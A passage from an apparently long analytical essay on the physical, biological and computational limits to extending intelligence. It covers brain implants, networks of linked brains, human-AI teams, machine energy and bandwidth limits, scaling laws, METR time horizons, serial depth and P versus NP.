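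Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still send only about 10 bits per second through an implant, so a telephone would work just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

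*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from adding electrodes. An implant may detect a word that is only one of several candidates, or one that the user is trying not to say. The user therefore has to select and confirm a word before it counts as their statement, and more electrodes don't speed up this step. Jiang still thinks more electrodes are worth having, because brain signals are noisy and a device may need to record a great deal to recover a few bits reliably. For someone who cannot move or speak, even 5 bits per second is an enormous improvement.

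All these rates come from people doing ordinary tasks with their natural bodies, and Jiang accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that never reaches the hands or mouth. This matters for Kurzweil's proposal, which is to share the work of thinking rather than send finished messages. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, so the corpus callosum could carry at most about 2.5 billion bits per second. An artificial region with a similar connection could exchange information with the brain much faster than a person can speak or type. The 10-bit limit measured in ordinary tasks therefore counts strongly against Musk's reason for building implants, but it doesn't show that Kurzweil's extended cortex is impossible.

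### Linking brains directly

Researchers have also tried to connect brains to each other. *When “I” becomes “We”* describes how the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues began with pairs of rats. One rat saw a light that showed which of two levers would give a reward. A computer read the activity of the first rat's motor cortex and stimulated the brain of a second rat, which then chose the correct lever more often than chance. One pair was connected over the internet, with one rat in North Carolina and the other in Brazil.

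In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) went on to networks of three or four rats. They implanted electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch, delivered one of two patterns of electrical pulses, and had a computer identify the pattern from the activity of the rats' neurons. Later tasks built on this one. In the memory task, the computer passed the decoded pattern from one rat to the next and finally back to the first, and all four steps had to be correct.

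| Task | Linked rats | Single rats | No stimulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling two patterns apart | 74% | 61% | 54% |
| Passing a pattern along four steps | 35% | 16% | 8% |
| Two-step logic problem | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Weather forecast | 41% | – | 17% |

In the forecasting task, one pattern of pulses stood for a rise in temperature or air pressure and the other for a fall. One rat received the temperature and two received the pressure. The computer combined their decoded responses using a rule the researchers had chosen, and sent the result to all three rats as another pattern. The rats only had to respond differently to the two patterns, and all the knowledge about weather was in the rule.

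The group could outperform single rats without any joint thinking. If four rats are each right 61 percent of the time and make independent errors, a simple majority vote with ties broken at random is right about 67 percent of the time. The computer also gave more weight to the most informative neurons, which probably explains much of the remaining gain. The rats did have to be awake and expecting a reward, so their brains were doing more than reacting automatically. But at 74 percent accuracy, a choice between two patterns yields only about 0.18 bits, and a trial of this kind took 25 seconds.

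In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) had two or three monkeys move a virtual arm together, with each animal controlling some of the directions of movement. A computer combined their brain signals but sent nothing directly from one brain to another.

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019), the best-known experiment with people, linked three people's brains without surgery. They played a simplified version of Tetris in which the only decision was whether to turn a block. Two senders could see the gap the block had to fill, but the receiver, who made the decision, could not. Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights flashing at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which light it was. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head then made the receiver see a flash of light for yes and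 nothing for no. The receiver chose by looking at one of the same flashing lights, and the senders could then answer again to correct a mistake.

Five groups of three people averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By design, the software reversed one sender's answers in 10 of the 16 trials, and receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender. The reliable sender conveyed 0.336 bits per decision and the unreliable one 0.051. The unreliable sender's figure is doubtful, because the team estimates that the small sample alone could add about 0.045 bits. Each decision took up to 10 seconds to read, the two pulses were 8 seconds apart, and the receiver needed up to another 10 seconds. A round could therefore take nearly half a minute, which gives the reliable sender about 0.01 bits per second, roughly a thousandth of the typist's rate.

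BrainNet shows that people can use a signal that reaches the brain without passing through the eyes or ears, but not that linked people can solve anything they couldn't solve separately. Both senders could see the answer from the start, and either could have told the receiver in one word. By the four criteria for one mind, the participants remained three separate minds communicating very slowly. To create a larger mind, a link would at least have to let one brain use what another was still working out.

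### People working with AI

Most people who combine their thinking with a machine do it through a screen. The important comparison is whether the combination does better than both the person and the AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, the combinations beat people working alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. They fell furthest behind on decisions, such as diagnoses or forecasts, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

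The benefit of combining people with AI also depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who were more accurate than the AI were apparently also better at judging when to trust it.

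Simple arithmetic shows why a person struggles to improve on a more accurate AI. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the person in 80, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 cases, of which the AI is right in 18 and the person in 8. If the person always knew which answer to believe, the pair would get 98 right. If the person tossed a coin at each disagreement, they would get 85 right on average, fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person must be more than twice as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right, and the required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

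A large trial in 2025 found an even bigger loss. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than a group using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Many users left out important symptoms, and many did not adopt the model's correct suggestions. Doctors might have asked better questions, so the result applies mainly to untrained users.

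People do perform better with AI than without it. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, and individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so we can't tell how much the people contributed.

A person can also improve the result and still be the slowest part of the system. A language model that generates 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words a second, while most people read four or five. Suppose a report takes ten hours, nine for drafting and one for deciding what it should say and checking it. If an AI does the drafting a hundred times faster, the report takes about an hour and five minutes. Making the AI ten times faster again saves only about five more minutes. An implant would not help much either, because the person spends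 most of the remaining hour reading and making judgments, and very little of it typing.

The person becomes the slowest part of the system once the machine can do its share faster than the person can give instructions, check the work and decide. People can delay that point by giving broader instructions. Zheng and Meister note that a paralysed person could direct a robotic arm with a few words, such as asking for a sip of beer, if the robot worked out the movements. A few bits can then direct a great deal of work, but the machine makes more of the decisions, and the quality of the result depends more on the machine than on the person's cortex.

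## What machines gain by not being brains, and the physical limits they keep

The fourth way to extend intelligence beyond the human cortex is to use machines instead of brains. Machines avoid many biological limits, but they still have physical limits, including energy and the speed at which data can move.

### What a digital system can do that a brain cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. The simplest is faster input and output. Someone who reads four words a second needs about seven hours to read a 100,000-word book. A language model can take in several books in seconds, because it processes the tokens of a passage in parallel. It writes more slowly, because it must generate each token before starting the next, but still far faster than people speak.

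Faster chips speed up a machine's internal processing by shortening each step. In the 2 milliseconds a signal takes to cross a synapse, a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second completes 4 million cycles. Adding chips lets the machine carry out more steps at the same time but, like adding colleagues, this helps only with work that divides into parts.

Memory is also easier to enlarge in machines. People can keep five to seven items in mind. A language model's counterpart is its context window, the most text it can take into account at once, which can run to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. But enlarging it leads to a version of the wiring problem of large brains. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones to work out which of them matter, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Some newer designs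 avoid this, but Genewein and colleagues still count very long texts among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

The remaining advantages exist because a program is separate from the computer that runs it. Engineers have a complete description of a digital system in its code and stored numbers. They can stop it, move it to a newer computer and start it again where it left off, whereas a person's mind stays in one ageing brain.

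Engineers can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Each researcher needed years of training, but if software could do the same job, a company could start 18 more copies within hours by taking computers off other work. The copies would share the original's blind spots as well as its skills.

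Finally, unlike people, copies can share what they learn without speech or writing. A neural network learns by making small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A thousand identical copies can each work out changes from their own experience, then all apply the average.

This last advantage is currently mostly confined to training, because developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Recorded experience can also mislead a learner. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the camera missed, a system trained on the footage may learn to brake for no reason. Genewein and colleagues mention that watching someone else's decisions does not always give a learner enough information to make good ones.

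### Distance

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two thirds of its speed in empty space, so it covers 6,000 kilometres in 30 milliseconds. A signal takes 15 to 150 milliseconds to cross a single brain, so a machine as wide as a continent would have similar delays.

Delay matters in proportion to how fast the parts work, and a machine's parts work much faster than neurons. A neuron can fire only a few times in 30 milliseconds, while a 2-gigahertz chip completes 60 million cycles. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, passes every token through 96 layers of calculation in turn. If its chips were at two sites 6,000 kilometres apart and had to exchange results once per layer, with a delay of 30 milliseconds each time, each token would take at least 2.9 seconds, compared with a hundredth of a second at a rate of 100 tokens a second. The sites of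 a continent-sized machine could still share memory and goals, but they would work more like a group of fast thinkers writing to one another than like one brain.

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that the speed of signals limits how much computing a system can use when it has to respond quickly. In one millisecond, a signal can travel through fibre to a point at most 100 kilometres away and back, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away cannot help, however powerful it is. The system could place copies of itself wherever it needs quick reactions, but the copies would then have to wait for one another before deciding or risk making incompatible decisions.

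Faster thinking does not shorten every delay. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to divide and chemicals to react. Simulation sometimes avoids the wait, but Takahashi argues that simulating matter to discover its unknown properties generally takes longer than the real process, because the simulation has to model events at a finer level than the one of interest.

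### Energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information always costs energy. The minimum for one bit is

$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and $T$ is the temperature, here 300 kelvin or 27 °C. The table compares this bound with brains and chips. The figures come from Takahashi and from Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, an estimate of how much machine cognition different energy supplies could support.

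| | Joules per operation | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing one bit, at the bound | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching one transistor | 10⁻¹⁷ | 3,500 |
| Brain using 20 watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 700,000 |
| AI chip of 2026, peak rate | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 14 million |
| AI chip in real use | 10⁻¹² | 350 million |

The brain's figure assumes 10¹⁶ operations a second. Neuroscientists disagree on what counts as one operation in a brain, so estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and 10¹⁶ is the middle of that range. The comparison also exaggerates how far brains and chips are above the bound, because one arithmetic operation erases more than one bit. Takahashi estimates that a low-precision operation might erase a few dozen, which would still leave chips in real use about 10 million times above the bound.

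Physics therefore allows machines much more efficient than the brain, but today's chips are far less efficient. By these figures they use about 500 times as much energy per operation, so a machine that matched the brain's 10¹⁶ operations a second would draw 10 kilowatts. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in theory go below it, though nobody knows when such computers might be practical. Physicists have also derived limits on how fast a given mass can compute and how much information fits into a given space, and today's chips are even further from those limits.

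### Memory bandwidth and links between chips

Machines are much closer to their engineering limits than to their physical ones. A chip can calculate far faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs from memory. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip that entered volume production in 2026, can perform about 50,000 trillion operations a second at its peak. Sharma gives its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data, as about 22 trillion bytes a second, compared with 8 trillion for its predecessor.

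Suppose a model has 440 billion weights of half a byte each, or 220 billion bytes. To write one token, the chip has to read every weight once. It can do this 100 times a second, so one user gets at most 100 tokens a second. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 88 trillion operations a second, less than 0.2 percent of the chip's peak rate.

Companies make better use of the chip by applying each weight they fetch to many users' texts at once. With 100 users, the same chip could write up to 10,000 tokens a second in total, but none of the 100 texts would appear any faster. A mixture-of-experts model can speed up a single user's text because it reads only the experts it needs for each token. Even so, on present hardware it is much cheaper to run many lines of thought at moderate speed than one at very high speed.

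Links between chips are a bottleneck too, especially in training, where thousands of chips may have to combine their changes to the weights after every step. At two bytes each, the 440 billion changes come to 880 billion bytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second would take about 70 seconds to transfer them, and the chips might be idle for most of that time. Builders therefore pack chips close together and join them with much faster links. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data can start to take longer than calculating with it, so each added chip contributes less.

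### How much thinking the energy supply could support

Sharma estimates how many brains' worth of computation a civilisation could run:

$$N = \frac{f P \eta}{C}$$

- $N$ is the number of brain-equivalents.
- $f$ is the share of all energy that goes to computing.
- $P$ is the total power supply, about 2 × 10¹³ watts today.
- $\eta$ is the number of operations per joule, about 10¹² for chips in real use.
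- $C$ is the brain's processing rate, about 10¹⁶ operations a second.

If all the energy the world now uses went to computing, it would support about 2 billion brain-equivalents, give or take a factor of ten, or about a quarter of the number of people alive. Data centres used about 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. Sharma's range for AI computing that year works out to roughly 200,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents.

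Sharma concludes that energy does not limit machine cognition today, because so little of the world's energy goes to computing. That is true, but energy would matter a great deal for the hundreds of billions of AI agents that Evans and colleagues expect. The model with 440 billion weights needs 88 trillion operations a second, which is less than a hundredth of a brain-equivalent. One percent of the world's energy could run about 2 billion such agents writing without pause, so 200 billion of them would need nearly all of the world's energy.

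More efficient chips would help more than new power stations. If chips became as efficient as the brain, the same one percent would support 10 billion brain-equivalents instead of 20 million. But these figures are based on raw operations, and a machine that performs as many operations as a brain may not think as well.

### What more computation buys

Researchers have measured how models improve as developers enlarge them and train them on more data with more computation. The results follow scaling laws, curves that relate a model's error in predicting text to each of these quantities. The curves are roughly power laws:

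$$L \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $C$ is now the computation spent on training, and $\alpha$ is a small number that researchers fit to the data. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Another tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what is left. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

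These are steeply diminishing returns, but computation has grown just as steeply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply effective computation by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate a millionfold increase would take six years. Investment cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely, since it would soon exceed the world's economic output.

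Model size and data also have to grow together. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, did better than larger models trained on too little text for their size. But developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade. Training a model naively on its own output can make it worse. Training seems to work better if the model first uses extra computation to improve its answers, or if it practises in simulations and on tasks that give clear feedback.

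Prediction error is also only loosely related to what people want from a model. A small drop in error might come with a valuable new skill or with no noticeable change. Some of the reported sudden jumps in ability may come from how tests are scored. Genewein and colleagues add that raw search fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess. Chess programs became strong largely by learning which moves they could ignore, and a scaling law for computation does not predict when the next such improvement will come.

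### Machines against one skilled person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes the best-known comparison between models and individual people. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. They then estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less time.

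*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) estimates that models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

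The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR (2026) revised its task set in January.

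The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also mean different increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

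Models do best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers can target because automatic checks show during training whether a model's answer is right. Judgment is harder to train. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check.

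Results from ordinary work are also lower. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap probably arises because everyday tasks come with vague instructions and depend on what colleagues know but haven't written down.

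Time horizons can also understate what models can do, because nobody can time a person on a problem that no person has solved. In 2026 OpenAI's models proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids under an outside force, can break down in finite time. A result like this is beyond nearly every individual mathematician, yet it can't be placed on METR's scale. Current systems are thus well ahead of most skilled individuals on some hard problems and behind an ordinary employee on some routine ones. METR also compares models with one person at a time, so even a horizon of several years would not show that a model could outperform a company.

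### Whether narrow communication makes people think better

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence thinks fast input and output may have a hidden drawback. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) divides a system's computing power by the rate at which it can communicate and calls the result its embodiment factor. He assumed that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ operations a second and that people communicate at about 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶. A desktop computer that performs 10¹⁰ operations a second and communicates at 10⁹ bits a second has a factor of only 10. In later slides, Lawrence (2026) puts the communication rate at 2,000 bits a minute for people and 600 billion for machines. The human figure is about 33 bits a second, close to the 39 that Coupé and colleagues measured for speech.

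Because people can share so little of what they think, each has to build a private model of the world and of other people. Lawrence describes someone who comes home to find their partner, whose mother they know has been seriously ill, silent on the sofa. Without a word, they go to the kitchen to make the partner's favourite hot drink. When the kettle boils, the partner bursts into tears, knowing that the other has understood. They exchange hardly any information, but they understand each other because of what they already know about each other.

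According to Genewein and colleagues, Lawrence later argued that this bottleneck forces people to form compact abstractions, and that machines that can exchange everything in full may never need them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to reason with human abstractions, though they are unsure whether that is enough. Whether machines can form fundamentally new abstractions is a separate question.

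Narrow communication cannot fully explain why humans form abstract ideas. A chimpanzee has nearly half as many cortical neurons as a person and communicates far less, so its embodiment factor may well be higher than ours, yet it does not form more abstract ideas. Limited storage could also create pressure to abstract. A language model cannot store every sentence in its training data, so it has to fit the patterns in trillions of words into a limited number of weights. Lawrence's argument gives a good reason to expect machines to form different concepts from ours, but a weaker reason to expect worse ones.

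### Whether one design can be enlarged indefinitely

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that AI developers are enlarging the wrong thing. Areas of the cortex differ in structure. The primary visual area has a dense fourth layer suited to spatial detail, while an area that responds to motion has thick fifth and sixth layers, which Seol links to combining signals over time. A transformer repeats nearly the same block throughout, whether for text, images or sound. Even the experts in a mixture-of-experts model have identical structures. Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, which links items and events in memory, and argues that a bigger hippocampus would not do the work of the rest of the brain. Seol proposes building a system of structurally different modules that communicate through standard interfaces.

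Convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, learned to recognise images well with much less data than later, more general designs. Those later designs also learned to recognise images, which suggests that a suitable structure saves data, not that a general one limits what a system can learn. Identical blocks in a network can also take on different jobs as training changes their weights. Bird brains suggest that the anatomy of the cortex is only one of several that can support intelligence.

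The argument is more persuasive about abilities that current models clearly lack. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that large pretrained transformers are insufficient for AGI, even with today's further training and tools, and they list continual learning among the missing abilities. Making a model larger does not enable it to learn from experience if its weights stay frozen. Adding a suitable memory might solve this, or developers might need a quite different design.

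### A ceiling at an unknown height

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow without restraint. He argued that speed alone is not enough because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Running a language model a thousand times faster likewise helps only if the model can make some progress on the problem and identify a good answer.

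Walsh also suggested that intelligence may have limits that can't be derived from physics. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and the pattern implies that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. That limit doesn't come from any physical law. Intelligence might have a similar ceiling that arises from its own complexity. Walsh saw no reason to think either that humans are close to such a ceiling or that it is far above us.

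The physical bounds cannot settle whether intelligence has a ceiling near the level of the best individuals, because they limit how much a machine can compute, not how much intelligence it gets from the computation. Results such as the Navier–Stokes proof are evidence against a ceiling exactly at that level, at least in mathematics, but are compatible with one somewhat higher.

Walsh gives an example of how a system could improve endlessly and still face a ceiling. Suppose it starts with a score of 100, its first redesign adds 50 points, and every later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its score keeps rising but never reaches 200. METR's time horizons show no such slowdown so far. But Walsh points out that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale. The horizons grow exponentially when measured in hours of human work, but the same figures rise in a straight line on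 a logarithmic scale. To tell whether the gains are shrinking, researchers would need a measure in which equal steps are equally hard, and Fithian's analysis shows that hours of human work are not such a measure.

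## Limits set by the problem rather than the mind

Some tasks are slow or impossible for any thinker, however capable, because of their structure. Larger brains, bigger teams and faster chips all face these limits. The limits support the universal claim, that no system can far exceed a human, only if some of them lie near the human level.

### Work that has to happen in order

The serial depth of a task is the number of steps that must come one after another because each needs the result of the last. Extra workers can't reduce this number. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that this severely limits a team.

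Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for the whole task. A share $s$ of the work has to happen in order, and the rest divides perfectly among $N$ workers. The team then needs $s$ for the first part and $(1-s)/N$ for the second, so it is faster than one worker by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

The table applies this to a task that takes one worker 100 hours, of which 5 percent has to happen in order.

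| Workers | Hours | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | just under 20 |

Adding workers can't make the job more than 20 times faster. Going from a thousand workers to a million saves about six minutes. Making each of the thousand workers twice as fast saves two and a half hours, because it also shortens the part of the work that can't be divided among them.

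The formula leaves out the time workers spend communicating, so real teams do worse than it predicts. But John Gustafson objected in 1988 that it also assumes a task of fixed size, when people with more workers often take on bigger tasks. If the ordered part of a task takes 5 hours and 1,000 workers then spend 95 hours each on the rest, they finish in 100 hours what would take one worker 95,005 hours, which is about 950 times as fast. This kind of gain is possible when testing a long list of possible drugs, but not when working through a single long proof in which every step depends on the one before.

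### Which problems are inherently sequential

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time to solve them grows with their size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors, working in parallel, can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the size. Adding a list of numbers is in NC. For a million numbers, half a million processors each add one pair, half as many add those results in pairs, and after 20 rounds only the total is left.

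Every problem in NC is also in P, since a single processor could do all the work. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, and they call such problems inherently sequential, but nobody has proved that any exist. The best candidates are the P-complete problems, because a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so helpers would mostly wait. One of the paper's formal examples is Rule 110, a row of black or white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight simple rules describe the whole system. Yet predicting a cell's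 colour many steps later is P-complete, and if NC is smaller than P, no method can always avoid a long chain of steps.

A system can always exchange depth for width if it has enough hardware. For example, a table that lists the answer to every possible input replaces any calculation with a single lookup. But for inputs of only 100 bits, the table would need about 10³⁰ entries.

Liu and colleagues note two further qualifications. A parallel method may handle most practical cases of a problem that is inherently sequential in general. An approximate answer, which may be good enough, can also need much less depth than an exact one.

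### Serial depth in language models

A language model has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), so it carries out the same number of sequential steps for each token, however hard the problem is. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others have proved that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, and all of them are in NC. If P-complete problems really are sequential, no such transformer can solve all cases of one in a single pass, even if it is much wider.

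Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. If GPT-3 writes a thousand tokens of working, it can do up to 96,000 layers of calculation in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can solve any problem in P if it can write a polynomial number of intermediate steps. Their proof shows that the right weights exist, but training may not find them.

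Liu and colleagues conclude that developers need to increase serial computation separately from total computation. Research on scaling usually reports computation as a single number, so a thousand models that each write 100 tokens count the same as one model that writes 100,000. Liu and colleagues recommend separate tests for sequential problems, and processors that are faster, not just more parallel. They also prove that repeating a step doesn't always add serial computation. Diffusion models produce images by refining random noise over many steps, but if the network that does the refining is in TC⁰, the whole process stays in TC⁰ even with infinitely many steps.

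The theory is convincing about the worst case, but it is less clear how much it matters for ordinary reasoning. Liu and colleagues present their claim that mathematical question answering is inherently sequential as a hypothesis. Their advice is also hard to follow on current hardware. According to *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which builds on the hypothesis, this hardware is designed for highly parallel work, and long sequential training runs are unlikely to become much faster. Sequential work is also slow when a model is in use. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of reasoning a million tokens long takes nearly three hours, and a second data centre would not shorten it. Experiments with teams of AI agents have also measured losses on sequential tasks.

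### Why more searchers gain so little

A search is easy to divide, because each searcher can try different options, but the number of options can grow much faster than the number of searchers. A problem with *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible answers. Each additional choice doubles that number, so doubling the searchers lets them handle only one more choice in the same time. A million times as many searchers can handle about 20 more choices.

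The table shows the largest problem that each searcher could cover completely in a year. The last two rows assume that checking an answer takes only one operation, or erases only one bit, but a real check would require far more.

| Searcher | Answers checked in a year | Yes-or-no choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person checking one a second without rest | 3 × 10⁷ | 25 |
| A computer checking a billion a second | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 55 |
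| A million such computers | 3 × 10²² | 75 |
| AI chips of 2026 using all the world's energy | 6 × 10³² | 109 |
| The same energy at Landauer's bound | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 137 |

Making chips about 350 million times as efficient, the most Landauer's bound allows, would add only 28 choices. A better method can gain more than that. The standard example is 3-SAT, a problem in which each condition involves at most three yes-or-no choices. In planning a party, one condition might be "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carla", and the task is to find out whether any guest list meets all the conditions. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 whose running time for n choices grows roughly as 1.618ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. Ignoring the time spent on each step, a computer that could try every combination of 55 choices could handle about 79 with this method. Each doubling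 of the number of searchers would then add 1.44 choices.

### P versus NP

3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P versus NP is the question of whether every such problem is also easy to solve, where "easy" means in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems, including 3-SAT, are NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all.

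If P equals NP and there is a practical method for solving NP problems, a computer could find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Theorists used to joke that proving P = NP would win seven $1 million prizes instead of one, because the winner could use it to solve the other six prize problems (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A practical method would also break much of the encryption people rely on. Anyone with the method would have superhuman powers of search, but someone would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving. However, P = NP would guarantee only a polynomial-time method, which might not be practical. A method that needed *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless even for *n* = 10.

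If P does not equal NP, as most theorists believe, no thinker has a fast method that works on every case of an NP-complete problem. This would not rule out superintelligence. People don't have such a method either, yet they plan routes and prove theorems. A system could be much better than people at both without solving the worst cases.

The worst cases also turn up less often than one might expect. *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) describes tools that solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems. These cases often have a structure that the tools can exploit, whereas the worst cases may have none. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that people rarely meet a problem they can't solve unless they look for one. Cryptographers do look for them, and hardness matters most in their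 field because a code is secure only if it is hard to break. Apart from breaking codes, Fortnow can think of few remaining real problems that would need P = NP.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow told anyone expecting AI to settle it soon "don't hold your breath". In November 2026, however, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many of them. This doesn't settle P versus NP, because an ordinary program can also do other things, such as examine single bits and choose what to do next.

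### A hardness assumption that failed

The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Better methods could slow this growth, but it would still be exponential.

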